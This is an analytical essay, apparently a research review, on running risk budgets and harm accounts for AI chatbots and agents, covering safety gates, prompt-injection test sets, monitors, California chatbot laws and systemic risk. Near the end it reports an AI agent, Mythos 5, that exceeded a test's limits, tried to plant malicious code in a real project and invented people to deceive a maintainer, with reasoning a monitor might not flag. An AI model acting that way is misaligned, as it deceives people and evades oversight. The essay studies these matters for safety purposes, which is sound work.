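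Under the proposal, an employer would have to report an unplanned dose above the annual limit only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 250 mSv, according to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). After four years at 10 mSv a year, an accidental dose of 90 mSv would go unreported. An AI provider shouldn't copy this rule, because a sudden jump in charges may be the first sign of a faulty update, even when the long-run total is low.

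### A privacy budget that refilled every day

Apple collects some data about how people use its devices, and adds noise to each record before it leaves the device. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to see how it managed the privacy budget. Each type of data had its own balance. Sending one record used one unit, and the balance rose every day, or every week for health data. Any unused balance carried over.

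For emoji, each record had an ε of 1 and the balance rose by one unit a day, so someone who typed emoji daily could have a total privacy loss of 7 after a week and 365 after a year. The settings permitted a loss of 16 a day across the four types of data that Apple had first announced, but one type wasn't yet working on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6.

Daily renewal weakens privacy most visibly when the private fact stays the same. Suppose a survey asks someone the same yes-or-no question every day, using randomised response with an ε of 1. Each answer is true 73% of the time, so an attacker who believes a single answer will be right that often. An attacker who goes with the majority of a week's answers will be right 91% of the time, and after a year will practically never be wrong. Better composition rules hardly help over so many answers. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the zero-concentrated bound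 on the year's total ε is about 274, compared with 365 from adding up the daily values.

Apple's users had more protection than this person because their records included no user or device identifiers. An attacker would first have to work out which records came from the same device, and Tang and colleagues leave open how much safety that adds. The settings they found are from 2017 and were already changing. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

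Renewing a budget makes more sense when the new budget covers new data. In W3C's draft standard for web browsers, each week of browsing has its own budget, which never refills. An AI account could likewise have a separate budget for each unrelated dangerous subject, so that moving to a new subject would not refill the budget for the old one.

### How quickly do AI harms fade?

Dangerous knowledge doesn't become less usable with time. A user who got the first number of the safe's code in January and the second in December can open the safe as easily as one who got both in a day, since the January answer is probably still in the chat history. Both answers should count in full toward the user's total until the company changes the code, and then both counts can drop to zero at once.

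Dependence on a chatbot may fade. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but that isn't enough to estimate a half-life. If an account adds 1 a day, its total levels off at 10.6 with a half-life of seven days, at 44 with 30 days and at 130 with 90 days. If dependence fades with a half-life of 30 days but the developer assumes seven, the recorded total will eventually be about a quarter of the true one.

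If a student has a chatbot write their essays, an account of lost skills should probably reduce the student's total when they write something without help. Time may be the wrong thing to measure, because the student won't get better at writing just by taking the summer off.

A count that tracks how far a model's safeguards have weakened can restart with each new session. A count of harm to the user, or of what the user has learned, has to continue across sessions, because the user still has the false belief or the information even if the chatbot's memory is deleted.

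The principle isn't sufficient on its own when a risk is taken repeatedly. Once a bank confirms a payment, the risk from that payment is over, so under the principle its charge could be removed. This is fine if the company only wants to know how much money it could lose right now. But a developer who promises a risk of at most 1% a year has to keep every charge for the whole year, including charges for payments that went well. If a 1% budget renewed every day instead, the chance of at least one misdirected payment could reach 97% over the year.

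### Break reminders as a simple window

California already requires some chatbots to display reminders based on how long a user has been chatting. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. A company running a companion chatbot must show users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. The law's definition of a companion chatbot is broad and probably includes some general-purpose assistants.

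This is a crude harm account. Every minute counts the same, whether the user is doing homework or describing a plan to run away. The law doesn't define when continuing use ends, so a company might restart the count after a short pause. A teenager could then have three chats of 2 hours 50 minutes each, with ten-minute breaks between them, and spend eight and a half hours with the chatbot without seeing a reminder. Someone who sees one can dismiss it and keep chatting. Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the law doesn't require them to report whether anyone took a break.

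A second law, SB 1119, will replace the reminder. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it replaces the old rules for minors with much broader ones, most of which take effect in July 2027. Companies will have to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law will also impose time limits on minors. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill made these limits default settings that only a parent could change.

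A time limit can stop exposure, which a reminder can't. Whether it will prevent much harm is unclear, because minutes are a poor measure of harm in adults and the large trials so far haven't included teenagers.

SB 1119 also requires companies to turn off a chatbot's long-term memory by default for children. That might make the chatbot feel less like a friend. It could also prevent the chatbot from connecting a skipped meal on Monday with a sleepless night on Thursday. A company could in principle record such warning signs separately and not use them in ordinary conversation, but it would then be storing sensitive information about a child.

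### Acting before the limit

A single cut-off at the limit gives nobody time to prepare. The NRC's proposed replacement for ALARA has measures that start much earlier. The agency gives three examples of levels at which an employer would have to act:

| Expected dose to a worker in a year | Share of the annual limit | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 mSv | 2% | Train the worker |
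| Above 5 mSv | 10% | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 50 mSv | 100% | Get special approval in advance |

The first two are existing requirements. They apply when the employer expects the dose, before the worker receives any of it. Martinez would prefer individual monitoring to begin at 1 mSv. Between 10% and 100% of the limit, the NRC mostly leaves employers to compare the cost of extra protection with the dose it would avoid.

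Measuring more accurately once an account reaches 10% of its budget would be especially useful for AI, because a classifier's small scores for harmless messages can add up to that much in half a day. If a slower, more accurate monitor then checked those messages, the provider could subtract the mistaken scores before they caused any trouble.

Warnings are easy to issue, and they can help people at risk of harming themselves or their own finances. A company warned that its payment agent has used half of its monthly risk budget might postpone payments to new suppliers. But someone collecting dangerous information could also use a warning to learn how much the provider has noticed and when to switch accounts.

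Slowing the service down works best for harms that fade. If the harm has a half-life of seven days, an account at its limit of 10 has room for a charge of 1 after a little over a day. Spreading 100 payments over a week gives the bank time to report the first mistake before the agent repeats it, but doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. For dangerous knowledge, a day's delay achieves little because the user can come back the next day.

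Human review is more flexible but takes a lot of staff time. If a service has 10 million users and 0.1% of them reach the review level each day, reviewers have 10,000 cases to read. At ten minutes per case, that is a full day's work for more than 200 people. It would therefore make sense to save human review for severe harms and for cases that the better monitor can't settle. An action should still count towards the account's total after a person approves it. Under the NRC's proposal, a dose above the annual limit would still count towards the worker's five-year total after the employer approved it, and the employer would have to tell the worker beforehand about the expected dose and its risks. Similarly, a manager's approval doesn't make a risky payment safer unless the manager checked the account number.

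Refusal is the only one of these responses that can guarantee the limit, and only if the charges are high enough. But an agent that stops halfway through a task can also cause harm. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records might leave half of them in each of two systems. Before starting such a task, the agent should check that the budget covers the whole task, or at least the steps needed to undo it.

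### A spent budget during a crisis

Suppose a woman has spent three hours telling a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts. Nearly every message has raised her account's total for self-harm, and the budget has now run out. If the system treats this like any other limit, it will refuse to talk to her when she may most need someone.

The stopping rule for repeated chance assumes that a refused action causes no harm, which is wrong here. Suppose continuing the conversation carries a 3 in 10,000 risk of serious harm, ending it 8 in 10,000, and connecting her to a crisis counsellor 1 in 10,000. If the account records zero risk for ending the conversation, the system will choose the most dangerous of the three options. If every option carries some risk, no rule can keep the total within a budget that is already used up, and the best the system can do is choose the option with the lowest risk.

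Continuing the same conversation isn't safe either, because models in Moore and colleagues' tests failed to discourage self-harm more often in long conversations. A fresh chat might restore the safeguards, but it would lose the hints the woman had already given, and assistants often miss hints that a user reveals one at a time. A better approach might be to restart with a short summary of the danger signs and keep the model available until she has reached a person.

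California's laws treat crisis help separately from time spent. Under SB 243, a companion chatbot may not operate unless the company has a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This applies to users of every age, from their first message. For children, SB 1119 adds a duty when the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Lecher describes it as a duty to alert parents. Eichen and Leong, who give more detail, write that the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent service. For a child who is afraid of a parent, the crisis line is probably safer.

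## What have tests of running risk accounts found?

Researchers have tested harm accounts mainly on recordings of agents working without safeguards, calculating afterward where a safeguard would have intervened. Yu and colleagues tested their ledger of five kinds of harm this way, and their results depended heavily on whether the budget covered a single step or a whole episode.

### How the ledger sets the gate

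Before each action, the gate uses the proposed action and some of the earlier steps to calculate a risk score from 0 to 1. It stops the agent if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers choose using the ledger.

The ledger records two kinds of event. In the first, the agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted, for example in an email, and later carries it out. In the second, a marked piece of private data appears in an outgoing message or payment. Failed attempts don't count, and neither does private data that the agent reads but never sends. A recorded harm stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage.

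To choose the threshold, Yu and colleagues replay the recorded episodes at 102 settings, from stopping everything to allowing everything. At each setting, they count the episodes in which harm occurs before the gate would have stopped the agent. They pick the most permissive setting at which

(1 + number of harmful episodes) / (1 + number of episodes)

is no higher than the budget. The extra 1 on top treats the next, unseen episode as harmful, to be on the safe side. With 492 recordings and a budget of 5%, up to 23 may be harmful, because 24/493 is 4.9% and 25/493 is 5.1%. The formula also means that small budgets need a lot of recordings. A budget of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999, even if none of them is harmful.

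The chance of harm in a new episode is then at most the budget, provided that the new and recorded episodes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. The steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way. Unlike the stopping rule for probabilities, this method does not require knowing each action's probability of harm.

But the guarantee holds only on average, across the recordings the researchers might have drawn and the episodes that might come next, so an unlucky set of recordings can produce a threshold that is too loose. The guarantee also lapses if the company replaces the model or attackers change their methods, because new episodes are no longer comparable to the old ones.

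The account also resets to zero every episode, so a budget of 5% per episode allows up to a 99.4% chance of at least one harmful episode in 100 independent episodes.

### Harm per step and harm per episode

The recordings came from AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which tool results sometimes contain an attacker's instructions. Two fairly small models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, each completed 984 episodes without a gate. The ledger showed harm in 130 of Qwen2.5's episodes and 221 of Qwen3's. Yu and colleagues then split each model's episodes in half at random 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

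For comparison, they set another gate by harm per step. A harmful episode scores 1 divided by the number of steps taken, and a harmless one scores 0. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and leaks a customer's file on the last one. Its harm per step is 1/20, or 5%. If every episode went like this, the agent would leak a file every time and still be within a 5% budget. Adding 20 harmless steps to each episode would halve the reported rate.

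The table shows averages over the 200 splits. The episode budget figures come from a gate that was given a random selection of earlier steps. This gate performed about as well as the researchers' preferred version.

| Model | Budget | Harm per step, with a step budget | Harmful episodes, with a step budget | Harmful episodes, with an episode budget | Harmful episodes, with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
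| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 22.5% |

All four cases stayed within the step budget by its own measure. But in three of them, as many episodes ended in harm as with no gate, and in the fourth, the share that ended in harm was three times the budget. With the episode budget, harm stayed within the limit on average in all four cases.

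The comparison is imperfect because the gate with the step budget received only the proposed action, while the other gate also received earlier steps. But the arithmetic of the leaked file is the same whatever information a gate receives. If a developer reports that 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, we still need to know how many actions a task takes to estimate the risk of giving the agent that task.

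### The price in unfinished work

Without a gate, Qwen2.5 finished 43.6% of its tasks. With the random-selection gate, it finished 26.1% at a 10% budget, 16.8% at 5% and 0.8% at 2.5%. Qwen3 finished 10.7% at a 10% budget and almost nothing at 5%, where the gate stopped 99% of its episodes. Some finished tasks included a harm, so these figures overstate the useful work. But the gate is meant to hand a stopped task to a person or a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks someone could have completed.

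Their preferred gate, G-CARB, uses only earlier steps that connect to the proposed action, for example because the same account number appears in both. At a 5% budget, Qwen2.5 finished 10 percentage points more of its tasks with this gate than with one that used the whole history. But a random selection of earlier steps of the same size did about as well. The scoring rule adds points for any private or suspicious text it is given, even if the text has nothing to do with the proposed action, so leaving some of it out lowers the score and prevents needless stops. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from offsetting this weakness in the scoring rule.

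The choice of steps did matter in cases the researchers built to test it. These included 80 leaks and 240 harmless near-misses, such as an agent that reads a private file and then emails only a public one. Every gate stopped every leak. G-CARB stopped none of the near-misses, the gate with the whole history stopped a third, and the gates with a random selection or only the current action stopped two thirds.

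In a small live check, G-CARB stopped 22 of 48 runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, and one of the 48 ended with a harm recorded in the ledger. It also stopped 7 of 16 runs without an attack. The guarantee covers only harms recorded in the ledger, and nobody knows how many the ledger misses because Yu and colleagues haven't compared it with human judgements.

### Adding up warning signs in a conversation

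A chatbot's log contains fewer clear-cut events than an agent's, so *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* counts warning signs. After each turn, its system measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed about people and organisations, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. It then adds the three signals together, weighted by default at 35%, 45% and 20% respectively.

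The researchers tested the weighted sum on 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. Half build up to harm, and the other half are harmless counterparts on similar topics. The sum ranked a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one 59.8% of the time, while chance would give 50%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. A general-purpose language model that read each whole conversation ranked every pair correctly.

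The sum did worst on conversations in which a user gradually collects facts about a person. The harmful conversations were about invented people, and their harmless counterparts were about famous figures such as Marie Curie. The software was counting facts about people, which is a poor measure of harm. It recognised more names and places in the harmless conversations and scored them as more dangerous, so it ranked only 16% of these pairs correctly.

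The sum did even worse on attacks written by people. When the researchers compared 750 of these attacks with 132 ordinary chats of the same length, the sum ranked the attack above the ordinary chat in only 8% of pairs. Ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do, and the system counts a change of subject as a warning sign.

A small neural network that learned how to combine the signals did much better, ranking 99.3% of the pairs in the original test correctly and flagging under 1% of harmless conversations. Some of this success probably came from recognising stock phrases. When the researchers had a language model reword the conversations and repeated the experiment, the network ranked 82.9% of pairs correctly and flagged 42.5% of harmless conversations. Another version, trained to ignore the type of threat, ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly in both experiments.

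A network that ranks conversations well still needs a threshold for flagging them, and thresholds chosen on one set of conversations didn't work reliably on others. In a test with human-written attacks, the first network ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly but caught just 21% of the attacks at the threshold chosen on artificial conversations. In a larger experiment, the second version flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. A developer would have to recheck the threshold whenever the product or its users changed.

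These tests don't show whether a running score beats a good check on single messages. The study's single-message baseline measured only change of topic and ranked 55.3% of pairs correctly.

### Does tracking history beat judging single steps?

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but in one of them an earlier event makes that action a breach of company policy. For example, whether an agent may publish a price promotion can depend on whether a manager approved it several steps earlier.

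A language model given only the final action flagged 9% of the breaches. When it was also given the earlier steps and had to first work out relevant facts, such as who had approved what, it flagged 96%. It wrongly flagged 6% of the matching harmless cases. A set of fixed rules applied to the full history still let through 92% of the breaches, so having the history wasn't enough by itself.

Cong and colleagues designed these tasks so the final step would look harmless. The gap therefore shows how badly a single-step check can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. In 24 control tasks where the final action was plainly wrong, the model caught every breach with or without the history.

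The researchers also audited four weeks of records from a real company's marketing agent. Only 8% of the risky workflows led to a breach, but in 61% the agent proposed a final action that would have broken policy, given the earlier steps. For example, one draft campaign contained internal pricing information and was about to go to an outside platform. The audit didn't block any actions, and the researchers confirmed the breaches it flagged by replaying the actions in a sandbox.

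Checking an action this way cost about $0.0028 and typically took 0.43 seconds. At that rate, checking an agent that takes 50 actions a day would cost 14 cents a day, and checking a million such agents would cost $140,000 a day. A provider of that size might well reserve the full check for actions that affect outsiders.

The system in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) needs less computation, at about 0.025 seconds per check, and comes closer to keeping a running total. A small trained neural network updates a summary of the run at every step. It gives one score for whether the next action is dangerous in itself and another for whether danger is building up. The system averages the second score over time with less weight on older steps, much like a decaying total. Lin and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score in each safe run, so their target for false alarms applies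 to whole runs, which avoids the problem with rates per step.

The table compares guards that mainly judge the current step with guards that use the history. In the two DreamGuard rows, the single-step guard is AgentDoG-1.5, another published system.

| Test | Mainly the current step | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues: breaches that depend on earlier steps | 9% caught | 96% caught, 6% false alarms |
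| Yu and colleagues: constructed leaks and near-misses | 100% caught, 67% false alarms | 100% caught, no false alarms |
| Lin and colleagues: SafetyDrift, where risk builds up | 56% caught, 59% false alarms | 96% caught, 4% false alarms |
| Lin and colleagues: AgentDojo, mostly immediate dangers | 77% caught, 20% false alarms | 77% caught, 29% false alarms |

History helped a great deal when the danger depended on earlier steps, but it had no clear benefit and came with more false alarms when the danger was in the current step.

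The third row deserves some caution because DreamGuard learned from other SafetyDrift runs, an advantage it didn't have on AgentDojo. The SafetyDrift test also appears to have included only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, since every reported detection and false-alarm rate is a multiple of 1/27. DreamGuard usually acted early, on average 3.6 steps before the first dangerous action.

Memory can help a guard recognise safe runs even if it doesn't help it catch more unsafe ones. On another set of security tests, Lin and colleagues removed the part of the guard's network that carries information from step to step. The guard then caught all of the unsafe runs, up from 77%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

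### Splitting a budget, and budgeting money and carbon

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide a risk budget among an AI system's training data, hardware and models. Suppose the budget is 10 units, with 4 for data and 3 each for hardware and models. A system with 6 units of risk from data and 1 each from hardware and models is within the total but over its limit for data. A monitor would watch what the system does, estimate how much risk comes from each source, and restrict the data, computing power or model responsible.

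Behaviour alone may not identify the source. A model's bad medical advice, for example, could come from poor training data, a flawed training method or both. Banerjee and Raju accept this and call the split a practical approximation. They support the design with proofs that rely on well-calibrated estimates, and with an illustrative example.

Their budget limits the current level of risk, whereas a harm account limits total harm over time. A system held at 0.001 expected injuries an hour would still cause about nine a year.

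*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) budgets an agent's use of tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for), money and carbon. Each has a natural unit, so amounts of it can be added without choosing weights. For example, two calls that cost $1 each cost $2 together.

Even here, the number of tokens a step uses can depend on what came before, because some agents resend all their earlier work with every step. If the first step uses 200 tokens and each later one uses 120 more than the last, ten steps use 7,400 tokens and twenty use 26,800. But a developer can measure this growth and plan for it.

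Before each call, Besanson's gate forecasts the cost, adds a safety margin, and blocks the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. In simulations with the budget set at a quarter of what ungoverned agents would spend, no approved call went over budget, but only 49% of tasks finished. When the budget was half of ungoverned spending, 97% finished, partly because the system also trims the text that agents resend. A softer method, which penalised spending and was tuned to meet the budget on average, exceeded it in 91.5% of simulated runs.

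The forecasts improved quickly because the actual number of tokens used was known after every call. Within about 20 calls, the typical error fell from around 4,000 tokens to little more than random noise. Harm accounts rarely have such feedback. If an agent emails a customer's medical details to the wrong person, it isn't told how much harm it caused, and its developer may never hear about the mistake. Besanson treats cost and safety as separate matters because the cost of running an agent doesn't determine whether it is safe.

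### Current practice and longer accounts

Official frameworks treat AI risk as something to manage throughout a system's life. Banerjee and Raju cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, two international standards and the European Union's AI Act. They point out that these frameworks are for organisations and don't calculate risk from what a system does. Besanson notes that the AI Act also requires automatic logs. These could supply the entries for a harm account, but somebody would still have to decide how much harm each entry represents.

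Some existing practices resemble part of a running risk account. OpenAI's monitor reads a whole sequence of actions, and California's break reminders depend on how long a child has been chatting. The published tests don't show whether any AI company or regulator keeps a cumulative total of estimated harm.

None of these tests followed real users for months or combined one person's records from several providers, so they don't show how well an account would detect growing dependence or a gradual loss of skill. All four systems tested for detecting harm start afresh with each task or conversation. The marketing audit covered four weeks but judged each workflow separately. The simulated fleet of purchasing agents shared an account for a whole day, but that account counted money at risk.

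In principle, Yu and colleagues' method could use a user's whole year as its unit instead of an episode. A budget of 1% would then require records of at least 99 user-years, which a large provider would have after its first year. The provider would also have to find out which of those users had come to harm. The threshold would be based on last year's model, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if the provider had since replaced that model.

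## Which harms can no running total show?

Even if every entry in a developer's running total of harm were exactly right, and nobody could evade the count by opening a second account, the total would still miss some serious dangers. Two very different situations can add up to the same number, and some harms can't be attributed to any of the people or actions being counted.

### One shared fault

Two companies each have a million users. At the first, each user faces an independent one-in-a-million risk of serious injury. At the second, the risk comes from a single fault in the model all the users share, which has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring every one of them. The expected number of serious injuries is one at both companies.

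| | Independent risks | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to each user | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of any injury | 63% | 0.0001% |
| Average injuries in the worst millionth of outcomes | About 9 | 1,000,000 |

The companies are equal under a budget for expected injuries, and the second would do better under a budget for the chance of any injury. Only the last row shows how their worst outcomes differ. It is an example of what financial regulators call expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few percent of outcomes.

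The two companies are equally dangerous to an individual user but not to a society, because hospitals can treat nine injured people but not a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar point about a 2 in 100 million chance of death. That is about an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which hardly anyone worries about. But if it is the chance that all of humanity dies at once, the expected number of deaths in a world of six billion is 120. The paper argues that even one expected death would be too many to call negligible, because people are normally averse to risk.

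Independent risks become more predictable in total as their number grows, which insurers rely on. With 100 million users, the first company's worst millionth of outcomes would average only about 150 injuries, and the second company's 100 million. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, prove a version of this for AI agents that share one underlying model: however many agents there are, the expected shortfall never drops below a certain floor. They use illustrative numbers and don't estimate how likely a shared fault is. Such a fault can spread quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI took two days to roll out an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, when 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

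A separate limit on the worst case could say that no single fault may injure more than 10,000 people. The second company could meet it by dividing its users among 100 separately built models. If each model has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that injures all 10,000 of its users, the expected number of injuries is still one. The harm account would show no improvement, although the worst fault is now a hundredth of the size. (The chance of some fault rises to 1 in 10,000, which is the price of the change.)

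Using several models as safeguards works only if they don't fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single safeguard, if they always fail together. Models that different teams trained on much the same data could easily share a flaw.

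The best defense of the account is that it could charge more for harms that happen together. If the charge is the square of the number of people injured, the average charge is 2 for the first company and a million for the second. But setting that charge requires knowing which users depend on the same thing, which nobody can learn by looking at users one at a time. Insurers allow for such shared dependence by estimating a "probable maximum loss", and *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests doing the same for AI services. It also notes that there are no historical losses to fit the estimates to, so they would have to come from analogies such as cloud outages. A cap on how many people one update can reach seems more trustworthy for now, because a company can count its users.

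### Harm to a public

Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether to build a flood barrier. Each would judge correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, so the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all follow the advice of the same AI assistant, which is right 70% of the time. Each voter is now more likely to be right, and a running total for the whole population also shows a gain, with the expected number of correct votes rising from 551 to 701. But because everyone votes the same way, the majority is now right only 70% of the time.

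Real voters already copy one another, so the real loss would be smaller. But the public would still lose variety, which no single voter can have. Trust in institutions and people's control over how their society runs are similar. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated two harms of this kind, the concentration of power and false information, among the most severe risks.

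*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single decisive event. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI trading has already destabilised markets, and they crash when a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Distrust from years of faked media then makes it harder to restore order.

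It's hard to say how much harm a developer should have recorded for one of those fakes in 2035, because its harm depends on all the other fakes and on a blackout five years later. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) distinguishes accumulated risk, in which small harms build up into a major one, from compounding risk, in which harm appears only when other problems occur as well. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains both, and a running total suits only the accumulated part.

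Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. But climate scientists can keep a running total of emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect whoever emits it. Nobody has found a comparable unit for distrust.

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that effects this tangled may be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh replies that they need to be tracked, and proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show that the attempt would succeed. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and test the models that would identify the danger points.

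The loss of control is even harder to count in anyone's total, because people may enjoy it while it happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, states and companies lose much of their reason to listen to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that are funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent.

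Suppose a tax office replaces its clerks with AI agents, and refunds arrive in a day instead of a month. No citizen's running total of harm would increase. The same could be true if AI agents replaced staff in the courts and the police. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society with less crime and better public services in which people still vote but can no longer change much.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people living on those payments would lose their leverage over the state. They also doubt that owning shares in AI companies would protect people's power, citing the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

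Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts all make matters worse, whereas people who expect to lose their jobs or influence tend to organise, and may do so long before the loss. This is a fair reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to lobby against restrictions, and they worry that AI could help a government predict and stop protests. If Jedlička is right, the harm counted today for automating a tax office would also depend on how voters react to it years later.

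The strongest reply is to measure these harms directly, at the level of society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from humans. Such figures could show a problem that every personal account misses, but a company couldn't use them to find out how much its own assistant had contributed. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows which levels are dangerous, or how to tell AI that helps people decide from AI that decides for them.

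Some of the loss can be counted person by person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked in real conversations for signs that an assistant might undermine a user's judgement. The rate was highest, at about 8%, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and very low in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A developer could add those conversations to a running total for each user. The tax office case would still be missing from that total, because it involved no conversation.

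### Harms that nobody has named

A running total can include only harms that someone has thought to measure. Before OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, its tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. Besides flattering users, the released model fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

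A harm account with the same categories as those tests would have recorded nothing unusual. This was an easy case, since the harm already had a name and researchers at the company were working on related problems. Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that people can't recognise in advance.

If a developer kept its old conversations, it can add a category for a newly recognized harm, such as flattery, and rescore them. The corrected total still omits harms that nobody has recognized yet. The developer could also leave a fifth of the budget unused as a reserve for those harms. This is sensible, but the reserve stays the same size however large or small the unknown harms are.

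OpenAI's remedy was partly to rely less on numbers. It now tests for sycophancy, but it has also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions are bad, even when the measurements look good.

### One grave act

In July 2026, AISI gave seven AI models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst of the 122 runs, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and invented several people online to press a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and all 19 occurred in ten of the runs.

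An agent can carry out thousands of harmless commands and then try to deceive a stranger into spreading malicious code. Its running total would be near zero just before the attack, and the unused budget would not help predict it. The total can be just as misleading afterwards, because an agent that commits enough trivial breaches reaches the same total as one that makes a single attack, and the total doesn't show which of them tried to deceive someone.

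A correct charge for the attack would exceed any reasonable budget, so the system would block it. But a check on the single action would block it too, without using the earlier entries. A defender of the account could better reply that earlier steps led up to the attack. AISI describes a sustained line of activity, including research on the project's maintainers and the use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. As with assembly from parts, a monitor that connected these steps might have stopped the agent sooner, but adding up their scores would not have connected them.

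The charge may also be least reliable when it matters most. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

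While attacking, Mythos 5 often gave unsound reasons for believing its targets were simulated, or didn't consider the harm at all. A developer who used the agent's own reasoning to calculate the running total could therefore add almost nothing to it just before the agent's worst act. Asking the model separately about the harm would give a better estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues add that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the faulty reasoning made it look justified.

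For acts like this, removing the means to commit them is more reliable than counting them. AISI is tightening its control of internet access during such tests. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if no reviewer can catch the act in time, only prevention works against irreversible harm. At AISI a reviewer did catch it in time, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

### Does a budget give permission to harm?

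Suppose the company with the medicines assistant has cut its expected injuries to 60 a year, against a budget of 100. It could now remove a safety question that takes each of its 30 million users ten seconds a year to answer. This would save users a combined nine and a half years of time annually and cause five more injuries. The expected total would rise to 65, still well within the budget.

Someone who believes in individual rights will object that the company has no right to make this trade. The five injured people each have a claim not to be hurt, and other people's saved seconds don't cancel it, however many there are. Expressing harm in money makes such trades look even more natural. Kasirzadeh illustrates one common definition of risk with a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations, at an average liability cost of $500,000, which makes the risk $5,000 per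 consultation. A company could compare that figure with its fee and forget that one consultation in a hundred gives a patient bad advice.

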